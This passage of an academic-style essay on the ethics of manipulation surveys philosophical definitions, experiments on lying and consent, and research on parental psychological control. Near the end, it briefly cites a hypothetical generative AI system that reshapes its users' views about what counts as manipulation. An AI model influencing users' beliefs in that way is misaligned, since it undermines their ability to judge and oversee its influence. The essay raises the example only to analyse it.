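Klenk states a similar idea as two conditions. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. The manipulator may know of excellent reasons, as parents often do when they choose whatever method will work because a small child doesn't yet grasp the reasons well enough. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible, so his definition can be used to identify manipulation but not to determine when it is wrong.

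Frightening stories are a hard case for the principle because fear isn't an argument. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that graphic portrayals of texting while driving are not obviously manipulative, even if viewers learn nothing new from them. Gorin suggests that this is because an emotion sometimes enables a person to recognize a reason. The therapist's client has known for years that phones cause crashes, and the story may finally get him to take the danger seriously.

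Fear can also interfere with judgment. Gorin describes officials who frighten the public before proposing a law that will strengthen their hold on power, so that people are too anxious to judge what the law would do. The insurance advertisement is a milder example. A viewer deciding whether to buy extra cover needs to know how often claims exceed ordinary cover, and a single dreadful case makes such claims seem more common than they may be.

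Gorin describes the most difficult case for the reasons principle, which involves no weakness. A man intends to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To prepare, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can check. She ends up believing only what a well-informed, rational person would believe. But if she later read about the plan in his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her from the start.

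Gorin answers that the man cared about good arguments only as a way to gain her trust. This seems right, but applying the principle then requires judging why someone speaks as well as what he says, and observers usually find motives harder to check than words. It is also unclear what counts as a reason. When James gives Jacques the best arguments against God's existence, Jacques has a reason to kill himself given his own beliefs, though perhaps not a good one.

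### What it does to the target's judgment

Under the growth principle, influence is acceptable if it preserves or builds the target's ability to decide alone. Breakey discusses David Godden's version, which distinguishes a person's epistemic situation from their epistemic agency. Roughly, the first is how well their beliefs match the facts, and the second is how well they can work out what to believe. Telling someone the right answer can improve their situation but weaken their agency. Godden therefore proposes that interfering with someone's beliefs for their own good is justified only if it equips them to understand and endorse the interference later.

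The mother at the kerb could meet this condition if she also teaches her son to look and listen for cars, so that by the age of ten he can judge traffic for himself and see why she frightened him. Breakey thinks that years of guiding a child's learning may satisfy Godden's condition, but he doubts that a one-off manipulation would.

One objection is that manipulation can build someone's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own beliefs. She may eventually thank the teacher, but the teacher still tricked her.

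Another objection is that influence can cause people to endorse it. Gorin raises this problem for theories that count people as autonomous if they approve of how their desires came about, since a manipulator can shape that approval too. A girl whose parents teach her to distrust everyone outside the family may grow up thinking they raised her well. Godden could say that they never equipped her to judge the question, but then her endorsement is no longer the test.

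The principle also gives little guidance in cases like that of the mother with dementia. Nothing her son says will restore her ability to decide alone, but he still has to choose between better and worse ways of treating her.

### What the principles imply about the story

The table shows how each principle applies to each teller, assuming that the therapist told her client at the start that she might use frightening material and that the con artist discourages the widow from phoning her daughter.

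| Principle | Mother and child | Therapist and client | Advertiser and buyer | Con artist and widow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Acceptable: the child is safer | Acceptable: the client is safer | Depends on whether the buyer needs the cover | Wrong: she loses her money |
| Disclosure | Acceptable: she could explain it when he is older | Acceptable: the client knows the method and the aim | Mixed: buyers know the aim, but the true odds might spoil the effect | Wrong: the truth would end the sale |
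| Authority | Acceptable: parents may do this | Acceptable: the client asked for help | Acceptable within limits: people expect one-sided advertisements | Wrong: she agreed to hear a real agent |
| Reasons | Acceptable if the fear fits the danger and she wants him to understand it | Acceptable: the story concerns the very thing he does | Doubtful: one vivid case hides how rare the loss may be | Wrong: a policy that does not exist gives her no reason to buy |
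| Growth | Acceptable if she also teaches him to cross | Acceptable if he learns to stop himself | Little effect either way | Wrong: he keeps her from checking |

The five principles agree about the mother, with some conditions, and about the con artist, so these two cases can't show which principle explains people's verdicts. They do show that the size of the gap in understanding doesn't determine the verdict by itself. People judge the mother more kindly, even though her advantage over her son is far greater than the con artist's over the widow, who may be as clever as he is.

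If a neighbor told the boy the same story to talk him out of his new scooter, the gap between them would be about as large, but the neighbor would fail all five tests. The size of the gap does not excuse him, just as it does not excuse the uncle with the shiny coins. This counts against the reply, which someone who accepts the moral reading of the parity premise might give, that the premise predicts the earlier result.

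The con artist's case has a different flaw, because he lies about the policy and steals the money. Suppose instead that he tells the widow nothing false and sells her a genuine policy at four times the usual price, and she never asks what other companies charge. The interest principle still counts against him, and so does the disclosure principle, since he could not tell her why he wants a decision today. The reasons principle is less clear, because the policy would pay for the loss she fears.

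### Cases that separate the principles

Changing one detail in each of the other relationships makes the principles disagree.

Suppose the therapist has told the story to dozens of clients and found that it works better if it seems to slip out. She hesitates and looks troubled, as though she has just remembered it, and the client stops reading messages at the wheel. The interest principle allows this. The disclosure principle does not, because announcing the hesitation in advance would spoil it. Under the reasons principle, only the danger is relevant to his choice, not her acting. Gorin would call this paternalistic manipulation, in which the persuader wants someone to do what he has good reason to do but chooses the means only because they work.

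The authority principle depends on what the client agreed to. He asked for help and probably didn't expect a performance. If the therapist had said in the first session that she sometimes uses techniques without announcing them, and he had accepted that, the principle would no longer count against her. This general warning would also have partly satisfied the disclosure principle, without necessarily spoiling the particular technique. People who think she did wrong may therefore be objecting more to the missing agreement than to the concealment.

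In the next case, the insurance company adds a caption to its advertisement: "We want your money, and frightened people buy more insurance." Some viewers laugh and buy the policy anyway. The company has admitted its method and its selfish aim, so viewers have little ground for complaint under the disclosure principle. But the caption doesn't make the policy more useful to buyers, and viewers still don't know how often people file such claims.

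Klenk has a similar example. Zaire is an online marketer and an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and who profits, but although she had not planned to have children, she begins to wonder whether she should. Klenk thinks the marketers seem to manipulate her, and he finds it especially pernicious that the advertisements work even though she knows what the marketers are doing. He also cites Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them.

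Openness still has some value, though it addresses only one of the possible complaints. A viewer who reads the caption can look up the odds or turn off the television, and someone who doesn't know he is watching an advertisement is less likely to do either.

Finally, suppose the boy from the kerb is now twelve, and his mother still tells him the story whenever he wants to go out alone. She loves him, wants nothing for herself, and says frankly that she tells it so that he will wait for her. He is bad at judging traffic because she has always crossed roads with him. His fear fits the danger, so she has a good answer to the reasons principle. She has also disclosed her purpose, and many people would say that a parent's authority still covers a twelve-year-old's safety, so only the growth principle counts directly against what she does.

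A defender of the interest principle can answer that learning to cross roads is in the boy's long-term interest. This is true, but it makes the growth principle part of the interest principle without showing that it is unnecessary. The mother could also defend each occasion, because on any given afternoon he is safer waiting for her, and the problem becomes visible only over several years.

Barnhill describes such a relationship at a later stage, in an example that Klenk repeats. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He believes she ought to feel guilty, and he is open about it. But Janice is an adult, so her father can no longer appeal to a parent's authority over a small child.

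### An expert who says only true things

A knowledge gap allows a kind of influence that involves no fear, flattery or falsehood. Breakey calls it rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader wants the listener to accept a claim.
2. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows a true fact that he might take as important evidence against it.
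4. She deliberately leaves the fact out, because she thinks that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Suppose the widow, after her experience with the con artist, asks an independent adviser about extra liability cover. The adviser honestly thinks she needs it and tells her about the boy and the van. He also knows that no driver in her region has faced such a large claim in ten years, but he doesn't tell her because he thinks she would make too much of it.

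The widow can't ask for a figure if she has no idea that anyone keeps it. As Breakey puts it, the listener "doesn't know what he doesn't know". To be more convincing, persuaders also tend to present themselves as frank and well informed, which gives the listener less reason to suspect that something is missing.

Breakey does not require persuaders to mention everything. They need not search their memories for contrary evidence, and if time is short they may begin with what they consider the most important points. But lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long conversation or over several meetings, and hiding a fact in the small print counts as suppressing it. If the persuader knows that the listener is already aware of a fact, leaving it out is not plausibly manipulation.

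The adviser's silence is manipulative because he knows something the widow doesn't. If she already knew the figure, it wouldn't be. On the conceptual reading of the parity premise, a growing gap should eventually make the word "manipulation" inapplicable, but here the word applies only because there is a gap.

Some of the five principles explain what the adviser did wrong better than others. If he is right about the cover, the widow benefits, so the interest principle may excuse him. Breakey warns that people tend to overestimate their own rationality, and that anyone who relies on this excuse needs to be extremely confident. The disclosure principle works better, because the adviser can't tell the widow he is keeping something back without prompting her to ask what it is. In Breakey's terms, he fails a "sunlight test".

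The authority principle depends on what she expects from him. She would expect a salesman to be selective, but she went to an independent adviser to avoid that. Breakey thinks doctors' position is ambiguous, because patients expect them to concentrate on medical science, but the rules of informed consent may also lead patients to expect to be told anything they would find relevant.

The reasons principle needs care, because everything the adviser says does bear on the choice. Gorin gives a starker case, in which a researcher invites terminally ill patients to try a new drug with worse side effects than their present one. He truthfully tells them that it extends life for twice as long, but not that this means two months instead of one. Many people would rather have one fairly comfortable month. The researcher manipulates the patients even though he relies on their ability to reason. The principle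 therefore has to cover how a persuader selects considerations as well as whether each is relevant.

Unlike the adviser, the researcher has no reason to think that the missing fact would mislead anyone. He leaves it out because he needs volunteers. His case therefore falls outside Breakey's definition and is worse than the adviser's.

The growth principle reveals a further drawback. The widow may abandon her belief, and stop trusting the adviser, as soon as someone tells her the figure. She has also missed a chance to practise weighing a frightening story against a low probability.

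The philosopher Stephen John, whose argument Breakey discusses, thinks experts owe people less openness than this. He argues that climate scientists have good reason to hide some of their working methods, because many people have an idealized picture of science and start to doubt well-supported findings when they learn that scientists normally exclude some data sets. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as a means to an end. He adds that lawyers also hold things back, but the public knows about their professional duties, whereas John's scientists would be acting in secret. John could answer that people will suffer if they act on false beliefs about the climate, and that their interests should count for something. The two men disagree about how to weigh the interest principle against the other four, and a definition of manipulation can't settle that.

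### Whether the principles compare the parties

None of the five principles, as stated here, compares the persuader's ability with the target's. The interest principle depends on who gains, and a dull persuader can gain as much as a brilliant one. Applying the disclosure principle means imagining an honest announcement. The authority principle depends on consent and roles, and the growth principle compares the target's ability now with their ability later.

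The weakness mentioned in the reasons principle doesn't have to be relative to the persuader. The recovering alcoholic has an addiction whoever tries to exploit it, and her rival doesn't need to be cleverer than she is. The principle looks like the best candidate because it mentions weakness, and almost anyone looks weak beside a much abler persuader.

Some of the principles do require a minimum of ability in the target, as Renzo's account does, since someone who can't understand a proposal can't consent to it. Gorin arrives at a similar requirement in several steps, starting with a rule against influencing people by processes that fail to track reasons. A severely intoxicated man waving a gun may be unable to respond to any reasons, so Gorin makes an exception for such people. But a doctor must not manipulate a cognitively impaired patient into a very dangerous procedure that would barely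 help her, so Gorin limits the exception to behavior that good reasons support. Then he imagines a man who is too depressed to consider a request for a loan today but could consider it tomorrow. The borrower should wait, so Gorin also requires the target's inability to be decisive and not just temporary.

In its final form, the rule makes manipulation pro tanto wrong unless the target is decisively unresponsive to reasons and good reasons support what the persuader wants her to do. This exception gives the moral reading some support, but only for severe capacity gaps. It depends entirely on the target's condition and what the persuader wants her to do, not on how clever he is. Breakey similarly argues that even demonstrably superior powers of reasoning give nobody a right to rule another person's thoughts or life, because each person's reason is for running their own life.

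The reliability reading gets slightly more support from the fact that a large capacity gap can make a principle hard to apply even if the principle never mentions the gap. The mother can't explain her method to a four-year-old, so anyone using the disclosure principle has to ask what he would say at ten, or what another parent would say now, and the answers may differ. Breakey accepts that some children grow up to resent what their teachers left out, even though he thinks leaving things out is usually acceptable with children. Gaps in knowledge and skill don't cause this difficulty, because a competent adult such as the widow could understand a con artist's plan if he described it to her.

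## Surveys and vignette experiments with adults

Most of the verdicts so far have come from philosophers, who may judge differently from people who have never tried to define manipulation. Some psychologists have asked ordinary adults to describe manipulation they have encountered in their own lives. Others use vignettes, short stories in which a detail is changed for each group of readers, to see how the change affects their verdict. Most of the vignette experiments are about lying or consent, and only a few measure how manipulative people find something.

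### Examples from people's own lives

In research that Queen Mary University of London announced in 2019, the psychologist Magda Osman asked people in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia to describe everyday occasions when they felt that someone had manipulated their behavior without their knowledge. Almost half of the examples came from marketing, including jingles, subliminal advertisements and goods placed at eye level in supermarkets. Politics accounted for 7%. New participants then judged how much free choice the examples left. They thought that shoppers and voters could still choose freely, but that hypnotherapy and placebo treatments affected people in ways they could not consciously control.

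*Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, a larger study of the same kind, had 961 participants of 46 nationalities, who each described and rated a personal experience of suspected manipulation. Marketing accounted for 45% of the examples, research for 11% (usually psychology experiments), media for 11%, politics for 3% and therapy for 2% (usually hypnosis). Participants believed they had kept some free choice whatever the context, and this time the context did not reliably predict how much they thought they had kept, or most of their other ratings.

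The two studies seem to disagree about therapy. One possible reason is that participants in the first judged other people's examples, while those in the second judged their own. Another is that 2% of 961 is only about 19 people, too few to show much.

The percentages may partly reflect how familiar each kind of manipulation is, so they do not rank the kinds by how bad they are. Most people see advertisements every day, and few have ever been to a hypnotist. Similarly, if asked for an example of a lie, far more people would probably mention an insincere compliment about a haircut than perjury, without thinking the compliment was worse.

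The ranking also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies in which people rated several real-world settings. In the first, 222 participants considered how much manipulation outside awareness happens in each setting in general, and they rated research and therapy highest. In the other two, 377 and 283 participants considered situations they had experienced themselves, and they rated media and marketing highest.

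Exposure could explain this, since people can suspect therapists in general without ever having been to one. People may also think that others are easier to manipulate than they are. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (2021) found that consumers believed less in marketers' power to manipulate when they thought about themselves than when they thought about other consumers, but only if they had a weaker drive to make sense of their surroundings.

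Participants in all of Osman's studies applied the idea of manipulation to companies and therapists without apparent difficulty. This counts against the conceptual reading of the parity premise, at least for gaps in skill. The larger study also bears on Byrnes's suggestion that the concept depends on a partly Western picture of free will. Its participants came from six continents, and where they lived did not reliably predict their ratings. But they rated examples they had picked themselves, so the study can't show whether people in different cultures would draw the line between counsel and manipulation in the same place.

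The questions also assume one theory of manipulation, because they are about influence outside awareness, which is close to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. A woman whose mother makes her feel guilty every Christmas is aware of the influence, so she would have little reason to mention it.

### What makes an influence seem manipulative

A more direct approach is to describe an influence and ask how manipulative it is. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) did this with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants imagined that a man had swayed them against re-electing a mayor. He was either a close friend who shared their worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview they didn't know, and he either gave reasons or gave none. Participants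 then rated how manipulative, objectionable and welcome the influence was, each from 1 to 100.

Among the 403 readers in the analysis, offering reasons made the influence seem less manipulative, and so did a shared worldview. The effects were similar in size, with regression weights of 9.1 and 7.7. The results were much the same among 428 readers of a second scenario, about a phone app that encouraged healthy eating.

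The finding about reasons fits the reasons principle, especially in the voting scenario. The app scenario is less clear. One version sent text messages with reasons for eating well, while the other flashed subliminal images of healthy food. The images gave no reasons, but they were also hidden, so readers who disliked them may have been applying the disclosure principle.

The finding about worldview is harder to interpret. A follow-up experiment separated familiarity from shared worldview, and shared worldview had the clearer effect. Niker and colleagues think people "preauthorize" those who share their worldview, meaning that they let such people influence their decisions more easily, without checking each attempt. This resembles the authority principle, because the target has in a sense given permission. But this kind of permission is easy to exploit. A salesman who pretends to share a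 customer's religion is manipulating her, but if she believes him, she may judge him less manipulative.

The ratings also bear on Byrnes's claim that people say "counsel" when they approve of an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. If approval were the only difference, ratings for "manipulative" and "objectionable" should have a correlation close to 1, a perfect match. The correlations were 0.62 for voting and 0.55 for eating. The words may therefore differ in meaning, but people answer single questions somewhat inconsistently, which also lowers correlations. Niker and colleagues treated the three ratings as measures of one thing, which they call undueness.

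*The honesty behind tears*, a 2025 experiment on crying, also measured how manipulative people seemed. Participants rated people 0.42 standard deviations more manipulative in situations designed to suggest manipulation, a difference usually considered small to medium. Tears raised the average rating more in those situations (from 3.99 to 4.44) than in the others (from 3.40 to 3.58).

Dekker's master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (2024), tested several philosophical accounts of manipulation against one another. It asked 100 Dutch respondents about an invented campaign that used social norms to influence energy use. Respondents tended to find the campaign manipulative if they thought that it bypassed reason or that its makers were indifferent to giving people reasons. Whether it seemed covert or deceptive did not predict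 their ratings, although they often mentioned concealment and trickery when describing manipulation in their own words.

These results only weakly favor Klenk's account over the hidden-influence and trickery accounts. Klenk was one of the thesis's supervisors, and the sample was small, well educated and recruited for convenience. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect of covertness. Leaving out the reasons made the campaign's makers seem more indifferent and more covert but, in contrast to Niker and colleagues' results, did not make the campaign seem more manipulative.

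### When people approve of a lie

Researchers know much more about how people judge lies. In an experiment from *Are Liars Ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014), 215 people judged a player in a game. The player knew that a random number was 4 and had to report a number to a partner, who knew nothing about the payments. Telling the truth would probably earn the player $2 and the partner nothing, while lying would probably earn the player $1.75 and the partner $1. Participants thought the player was more moral if he lied.

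In a later experiment, Levine and Schweitzer varied the payments to each side separately. Participants judged lies that helped the partner to be moral, whatever they cost the liar, and lies that neither helped nor harmed anyone else to be immoral. They cared about what happened to the person who heard the lie and gave little weight to what the liar gained. This supports the version of the interest principle that allows a persuader to profit, like the shopkeeper who truthfully praises a warm coat.

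Emma Levine then looked for the everyday situations in which people accept lying. In *Community standards of deception* (2022), she identifies eight rules that most people follow and recognize once someone states them. A 2019 draft, also called *Community standards of deception*, had nine, and describes experiments that tested how each rule affected people's approval of a lie. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, most participants accepted:

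- lies to people who are emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth
- lies that help someone save face in public or concentrate on something important
- lies about matters that are subjective, trivial or beyond the target's control

In one vignette, a manager has a list of employees to lay off within a month, and one of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news about the reorganization. Just under 23% of participants thought the manager could acceptably lie to her. The share rose to 52% when the story added that she was getting married the next day.

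Levine argues that people approve of a lie when the truth would do unnecessary harm. She counts harm as unnecessary if the truth would hurt and the target could not learn from it or use it later. The employee will need to know about her job, but she can do little about it on her wedding day. In another of Levine's studies, some participants imagined telling the lie, some imagined hearing it, and others judged it as outsiders. A majority of each group endorsed lying when the truth would cause great immediate pain and have little lasting value.

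The eight rules seem to be shortcuts for this explanation, and they can mislead when they give a different answer from it. Suppose a dying woman asks her nephew whether her tomato plants survived the frost. They didn't, but she can do nothing about it, and many people would let him say they are fine. If she asks whether he has been selling her furniture, and he has, the truth could still be useful because she may want to change her will. She is equally close to death in both cases, but only the first lie is acceptable under Levine's explanation.

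The rules about fragility, death and confusion all concern what the target can understand or use. To that extent, people relax the standard of honesty when the target is less capable, as the moral reading of the parity premise predicts. But none of the eight rules depends on how clever the liar is, and several apply between equals. For example, participants would accept a white lie to a colleague whose suit fits badly if he is about to give a presentation and has no time to change.

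A verdict of "acceptable" also doesn't show whether respondents think the target's confusion removes the wrong of lying, as the moral reading requires, or think the wrong remains but kindness outweighs it.

### Lies that rest on a guess

In Levine's stories, the reader knows roughly what the truth would do to the listener, but liars in real life often have to guess. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) reprints seven studies of such lies, with 2,260 participants in total, that Lupoli ran with Levine and Adam Greenberg. They call a lie paternalistic if the liar means to help but has to make assumptions about what is good for the target. A man who praises a colleague's poor presentation to protect her feelings is lying paternalistically, unless he has good reason to think she would prefer praise to criticism.

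In the first study, 192 adults played a game for small cash prizes. Each believed that another player, the sender, had seen the result of a coin toss and reported it to them. The sender was actually a computer. The participants then named a result, and which of two prizes they got depended on whether they were right. Only the sender knew what the prizes were, and the sender had nothing to gain either way. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the prizes and whether the sender had lied.

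For some participants, believing the lie led to two lottery tickets instead of one, so the lie clearly helped them. For others, it led to a different gamble. One was a 50% chance of $1 and the other a 25% chance of $2.25, and people in a pilot study had liked the two about equally. Participants then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

| What the lie led to | Average rating if the sender told the truth | Average rating if the sender lied |
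|---|---|---|
| Two tickets instead of one | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| A different gamble | 4.94 | 3.62 |

The preference for the helpful liar was modest (*d* = 0.39) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The dislike of the paternalistic liar was very large (*d* = 1.20).

Across the seven studies, Lupoli and his co-authors found three reasons for this dislike. Targets doubted that the liar meant well, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. The doubt about motives may have been unfair, because in a separate pilot study, the 44 real senders who chose to lie agreed on average that they had picked the message they believed was best for the other player. Senders who explained their good intentions repaired only some of the damage.

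People disliked paternalistic lies even when the lie got them the prize they preferred. The interest principle can't easily explain that, because they had lost nothing. They complained that the lie violated their autonomy, which fits the authority principle better, since nobody had asked the sender to decide for them.

The third reason matters most for the prediction gap. If people object to paternalistic lies partly because the liar guesses badly, they might object less when the liar rarely guesses wrong. Lupoli and his co-authors describe paternalism as a matter of degree, and a lie becomes less paternalistic as the liar learns more about what the target wants. A persuader who could predict people perfectly would never need to guess, so people might judge all of its well-meant lies as they judge the lie about the extra lottery ticket.

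That doesn't follow, because anyone can see that two tickets are better than one, so the target could check that the lie had helped. If a husband hides a job offer from his wife because he is sure she would have been miserable in the job, he may be right, but she has only his word for it. The participants who got their preferred prize don't settle the question either, because the sender couldn't have known what they preferred and was just lucky. An experiment on this question would need a liar who knows the target's preferences and a target who has good evidence that the liar knows them.

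### Agreement from people who were able to refuse

The authority principle relies on consent, so it matters what people think consent is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. Courts have long taken a similar view of fraud. In 1888, a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had persuaded a young woman to board a ship to Panama. He had promised her a job as a governess but meant to put her to work in a brothel. She had agreed to go, but the court held that his lie made her agreement worthless.

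Most people seem to disagree with the general rule that deception invalidates consent. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), gave Americans more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. In each, someone agreed to a proposal that they would have refused if the other party had not lied. Large majorities said that this person had consented, though most respondents thought that coercion and incapacity invalidate consent. They also thought that a lie about what the activity is undermined consent more than a lie about something incidental to it, which is close to an old distinction in the common law.

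A second set of experiments may explain why deception and incapacity have such different effects. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) separated the ability to make a decision properly from the use of that ability. In one story, a doctor offers Marvin an operation on his ankle. In the first version, Marvin thinks it over carefully and agrees. In the second, he is just as capable of thinking it over but agrees without any thought. In the third, he agrees without thinking because he is incapable of weighing the pros and cons. Other participants read similar stories about sex or a police search.

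The 364 participants in the analysis rated on a seven-point scale how far the "yes" counted as consent. The careful decision averaged 5.98, the thoughtless one 6.38 and the incapable one 4.78. Participants were less inclined to say that the capable but thoughtless character had made the right choice than that the careful one had, but they still thought he had consented.

The second study gave Marvin more specific failings: acting on impulse, giving in to peer pressure, not informing himself or relying on a superstition. The story also said that surgery was the wrong choice for him. Average ratings of his consent followed a similar pattern: 6.15 when he decided carefully, 5.93 when he was capable of deciding carefully but didn't, and 5.21 when he was incapable of it. In both studies, the average was above the middle of the scale even when Marvin was incapable, so people still tended to believe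 he had consented, but less strongly.

In the third study's vignette, Sam visits Jessica in hospital, where she is recovering from a procedure, and asks whether he may sell her diamond bracelet. He cares only about the money and suspects that she will regret agreeing. She says yes, and he sells it to Melanie, who knows none of this. The table shows the results from 153 participants.

| Jessica's decision | Consent was valid (1–7) | Sam acted permissibly (1–7) | Melanie is now the rightful owner |
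|---|---|---|---|
| Able to decide and thinks it through | 5.84 | 4.14 | 81% |
| Able to decide but doesn't think | 4.80 | 2.43 | 57% |
| Too heavily medicated to decide | 2.75 | 1.61 | 21% |

This time, failing to think did lower the consent rating. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants did not fully believe the story's statement that Jessica's mind was clear. Several wrote that surgery and the stress of being in hospital must have affected her, and the carelessness of her decision may itself have made her seem incapable of a better one.

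The table also shows that when Jessica was able to decide but didn't think, participants mostly thought that Sam had done wrong but still leaned towards saying that she had consented. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers think the same may be true of people who agree because of a lie. They can still reason and could have checked what they heard, so their consent would stand even if the liar behaved badly.

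### A competent adult and a very skilled persuader

Suppose the letting agent skilfully gets the first-time tenant to sign the lease without considering the cost of heating, although she could have considered it. If people judge her as they judged Marvin, they will say that she agreed to the lease, even if they disapprove of the agent. Sommers's findings suggest that many would still say she agreed if he had lied about the heating bill.

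A skill gap therefore gives a competent adult less protection than a capacity gap does, at least in popular opinion. This is a problem for the authority principle, because if consent means what most of Sommers's respondents thought, a persuader could excuse almost any trick by pointing out that the target said yes. The principle needs either a stricter idea of consent, such as the one medical ethicists use, or a requirement that the target agree to the method of persuasion as well as the result.

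None of these consent experiments compared a skilled persuader with a clumsy one, so we don't know what people would say if the agent were so persuasive that hardly anyone could resist him. They might think that the tenant could still think clearly and should have asked about the heating. Or they might decide that nobody in her position could really choose, and judge her more like the medicated Jessica. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers speculate that careful thinking may matter more to consent when the person asking seems to be exploiting or coercing someone.

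Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's first study offers a faint hint that unequal power matters. Participants gave lower consent ratings when two police officers asked to search a home than when a doctor proposed surgery or a date proposed sex. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers mention the officers' greater power as a possible reason, but also say that participants may simply have disliked the search.

Research on responsibility seems at odds with the findings on consent. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo confirmed earlier findings that people hold someone less responsible for an act if another person manipulated them into it. Byrnes describes everyday thinking about Bob and the button in roughly the same way. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people regard consent as valid only when the person giving it is responsible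 for the decision. If so, manipulation should weaken consent, though perhaps plain lying doesn't. Researchers could test this by rerunning Sommers's scenarios with persuaders who use guilt, flattery or selected truths instead of lies.

### How much the answers can show

That experiment matters because much of the evidence about adults comes from studies of related concepts, such as lying. The beggar outside the chocolate shop tells no lies, so research on lying doesn't show how people would judge him. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes the empirical study of manipulation as still in its infancy, and names only Osman and her colleague Christos Bechlivanidis as having explicitly studied what ordinary people think manipulation is. The literature is certainly thin, but that seems slightly too strict, since Niker and colleagues asked directly how manipulative an influence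 was.

Most of the participants were Westerners, and many were Americans doing paid tasks online. Osman's larger study is an exception. Some experiments also lost a large share of their participants. Of the 303 participants in the study of Jessica's bracelet, 143 failed an attention check and another seven wrote gibberish, so the results describe the more attentive half. The stories were mostly hypothetical. Lupoli's lottery involved real money, but only a dollar or two, which is much less than a widow's savings.

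Fleur Jongepier and Klenk raise a more basic doubt about whether researchers can learn what manipulation is from laypeople's intuitions, since it may be a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply. The objection has less force here because the parity premise is partly about whether people's ordinary judgments break down, and testing that requires collecting those judgments. It would matter more in a survey meant to decide between Gorin's definition and Noggle's.

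Popular opinion also cannot be the final authority on what counts as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* gives the example of a generative AI system that changes its users' views about what manipulation is. If those views settled the question, the system's influence could stop being manipulative because its users no longer thought it was.

In vignette studies, researchers also tell readers things that people outside the laboratory have to work out for themselves, such as whether Marvin can weigh the pros and cons, whether the sender lied and what the prizes were. A nurse who overhears Sam asking about the bracelet would have to decide whether the medication had affected Jessica's judgment. Another nurse might decide differently, even if both would judge every version of the story the same way.

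## Developmental studies of parents and children

A parent has about as large an advantage over a newborn as one person can have over another, and most of it disappears within twenty years. Research on families can therefore show whether people's judgments change as the gap in capacity closes. It also includes the weaker party's opinions. Psychologists have asked children as young as six what parents may decide for them, and children as young as seven how a mother should discipline her son.

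### Setting rules and working on feelings

Psychologists distinguish behavioral control, in which parents set rules and check whether the child keeps them, from psychological control, in which parents try to influence the child's thoughts and feelings. They may make the child feel guilty, withdraw their love or tell her that she doesn't feel what she says she feels. *Antecedents and Child Quality-of-Life Outcomes of Parental Psychological Control* (Zhu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of psychological control to Schaefer, who wrote in 1965 of covert methods that "would not permit the child to develop as an individual apart from the parent".

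Much of the later research builds on Barber's *Parental psychological control* (1996), which describes control that "constrains, invalidates, and manipulates" children's emotional experience. In Barber's widely used questionnaire, young people rate eight statements about parents who cut them short, dismiss their feelings, attack them personally or withdraw love. Researchers often add statements about guilt. The longer set in *Parental Psychological Control and Risk-Taking among Taiwanese Adolescents and Emerging Adults* includes a father who won't look at a child who has disappointed him, one who is always trying to change how the child feels or thinks, and one who lists everything he has done for the child. The statements about behavioral control in *The Relations of Parental Autonomy Support, Parental Control, and Filial Piety* sound much milder, describing parents who ask what happens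 at school or want a say before the child makes weekend plans with friends.

A mother who doesn't want her fourteen-year-old daughter to go to a party can forbid it, or she can turn cold until the girl decides to stay home. The ban leaves the girl less choice, but she can argue with it and still believe her mother is wrong. The coldness gives her no information about the party and makes her mother's affection depend on what she decides. It fits the accounts of manipulation as pressure better than the account of it as hidden influence, because a daughter usually notices when her mother stops speaking to her.

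Open firmness can also work well. According to Robichaud and Mageau (2020), experiments on children who keep breaking rules have found that logical consequences, such as having a child scrub the wall she drew on, have advantages over mild punishment and over reasoning alone.

One statement in the longer questionnaires appears to conflict with the growth principle. It describes parents who say that the child will appreciate all their decisions when she grows up, and researchers count agreement with it as a sign of psychological control. Yet Godden would justify some interference by the child's later ability to understand and endorse it. The two views are compatible if what matters is whether the parents equip her to judge their decisions or only tell her that she will agree one day, to end the conversation.

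Barber's definition already contains the word "manipulates", so high scores on his questionnaire show only that young people recognize these methods at home, not that ordinary people condemn them. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether the methods do harm or whether children object to them.

### Harm, age and motive

In three studies, Barber found that parents' psychological control predicted depression in young people and, in some cases, delinquency. It did so particularly when the young people themselves rated their parents. Behavioral control was related mainly to delinquency and similar problems.

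*Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 238 studies covering 126,423 participants. Support for a child's autonomy correlated at 0.30 with the child's well-being, which is moderate for such research. The researchers also found harms from psychological control in children of every age group and both sexes.

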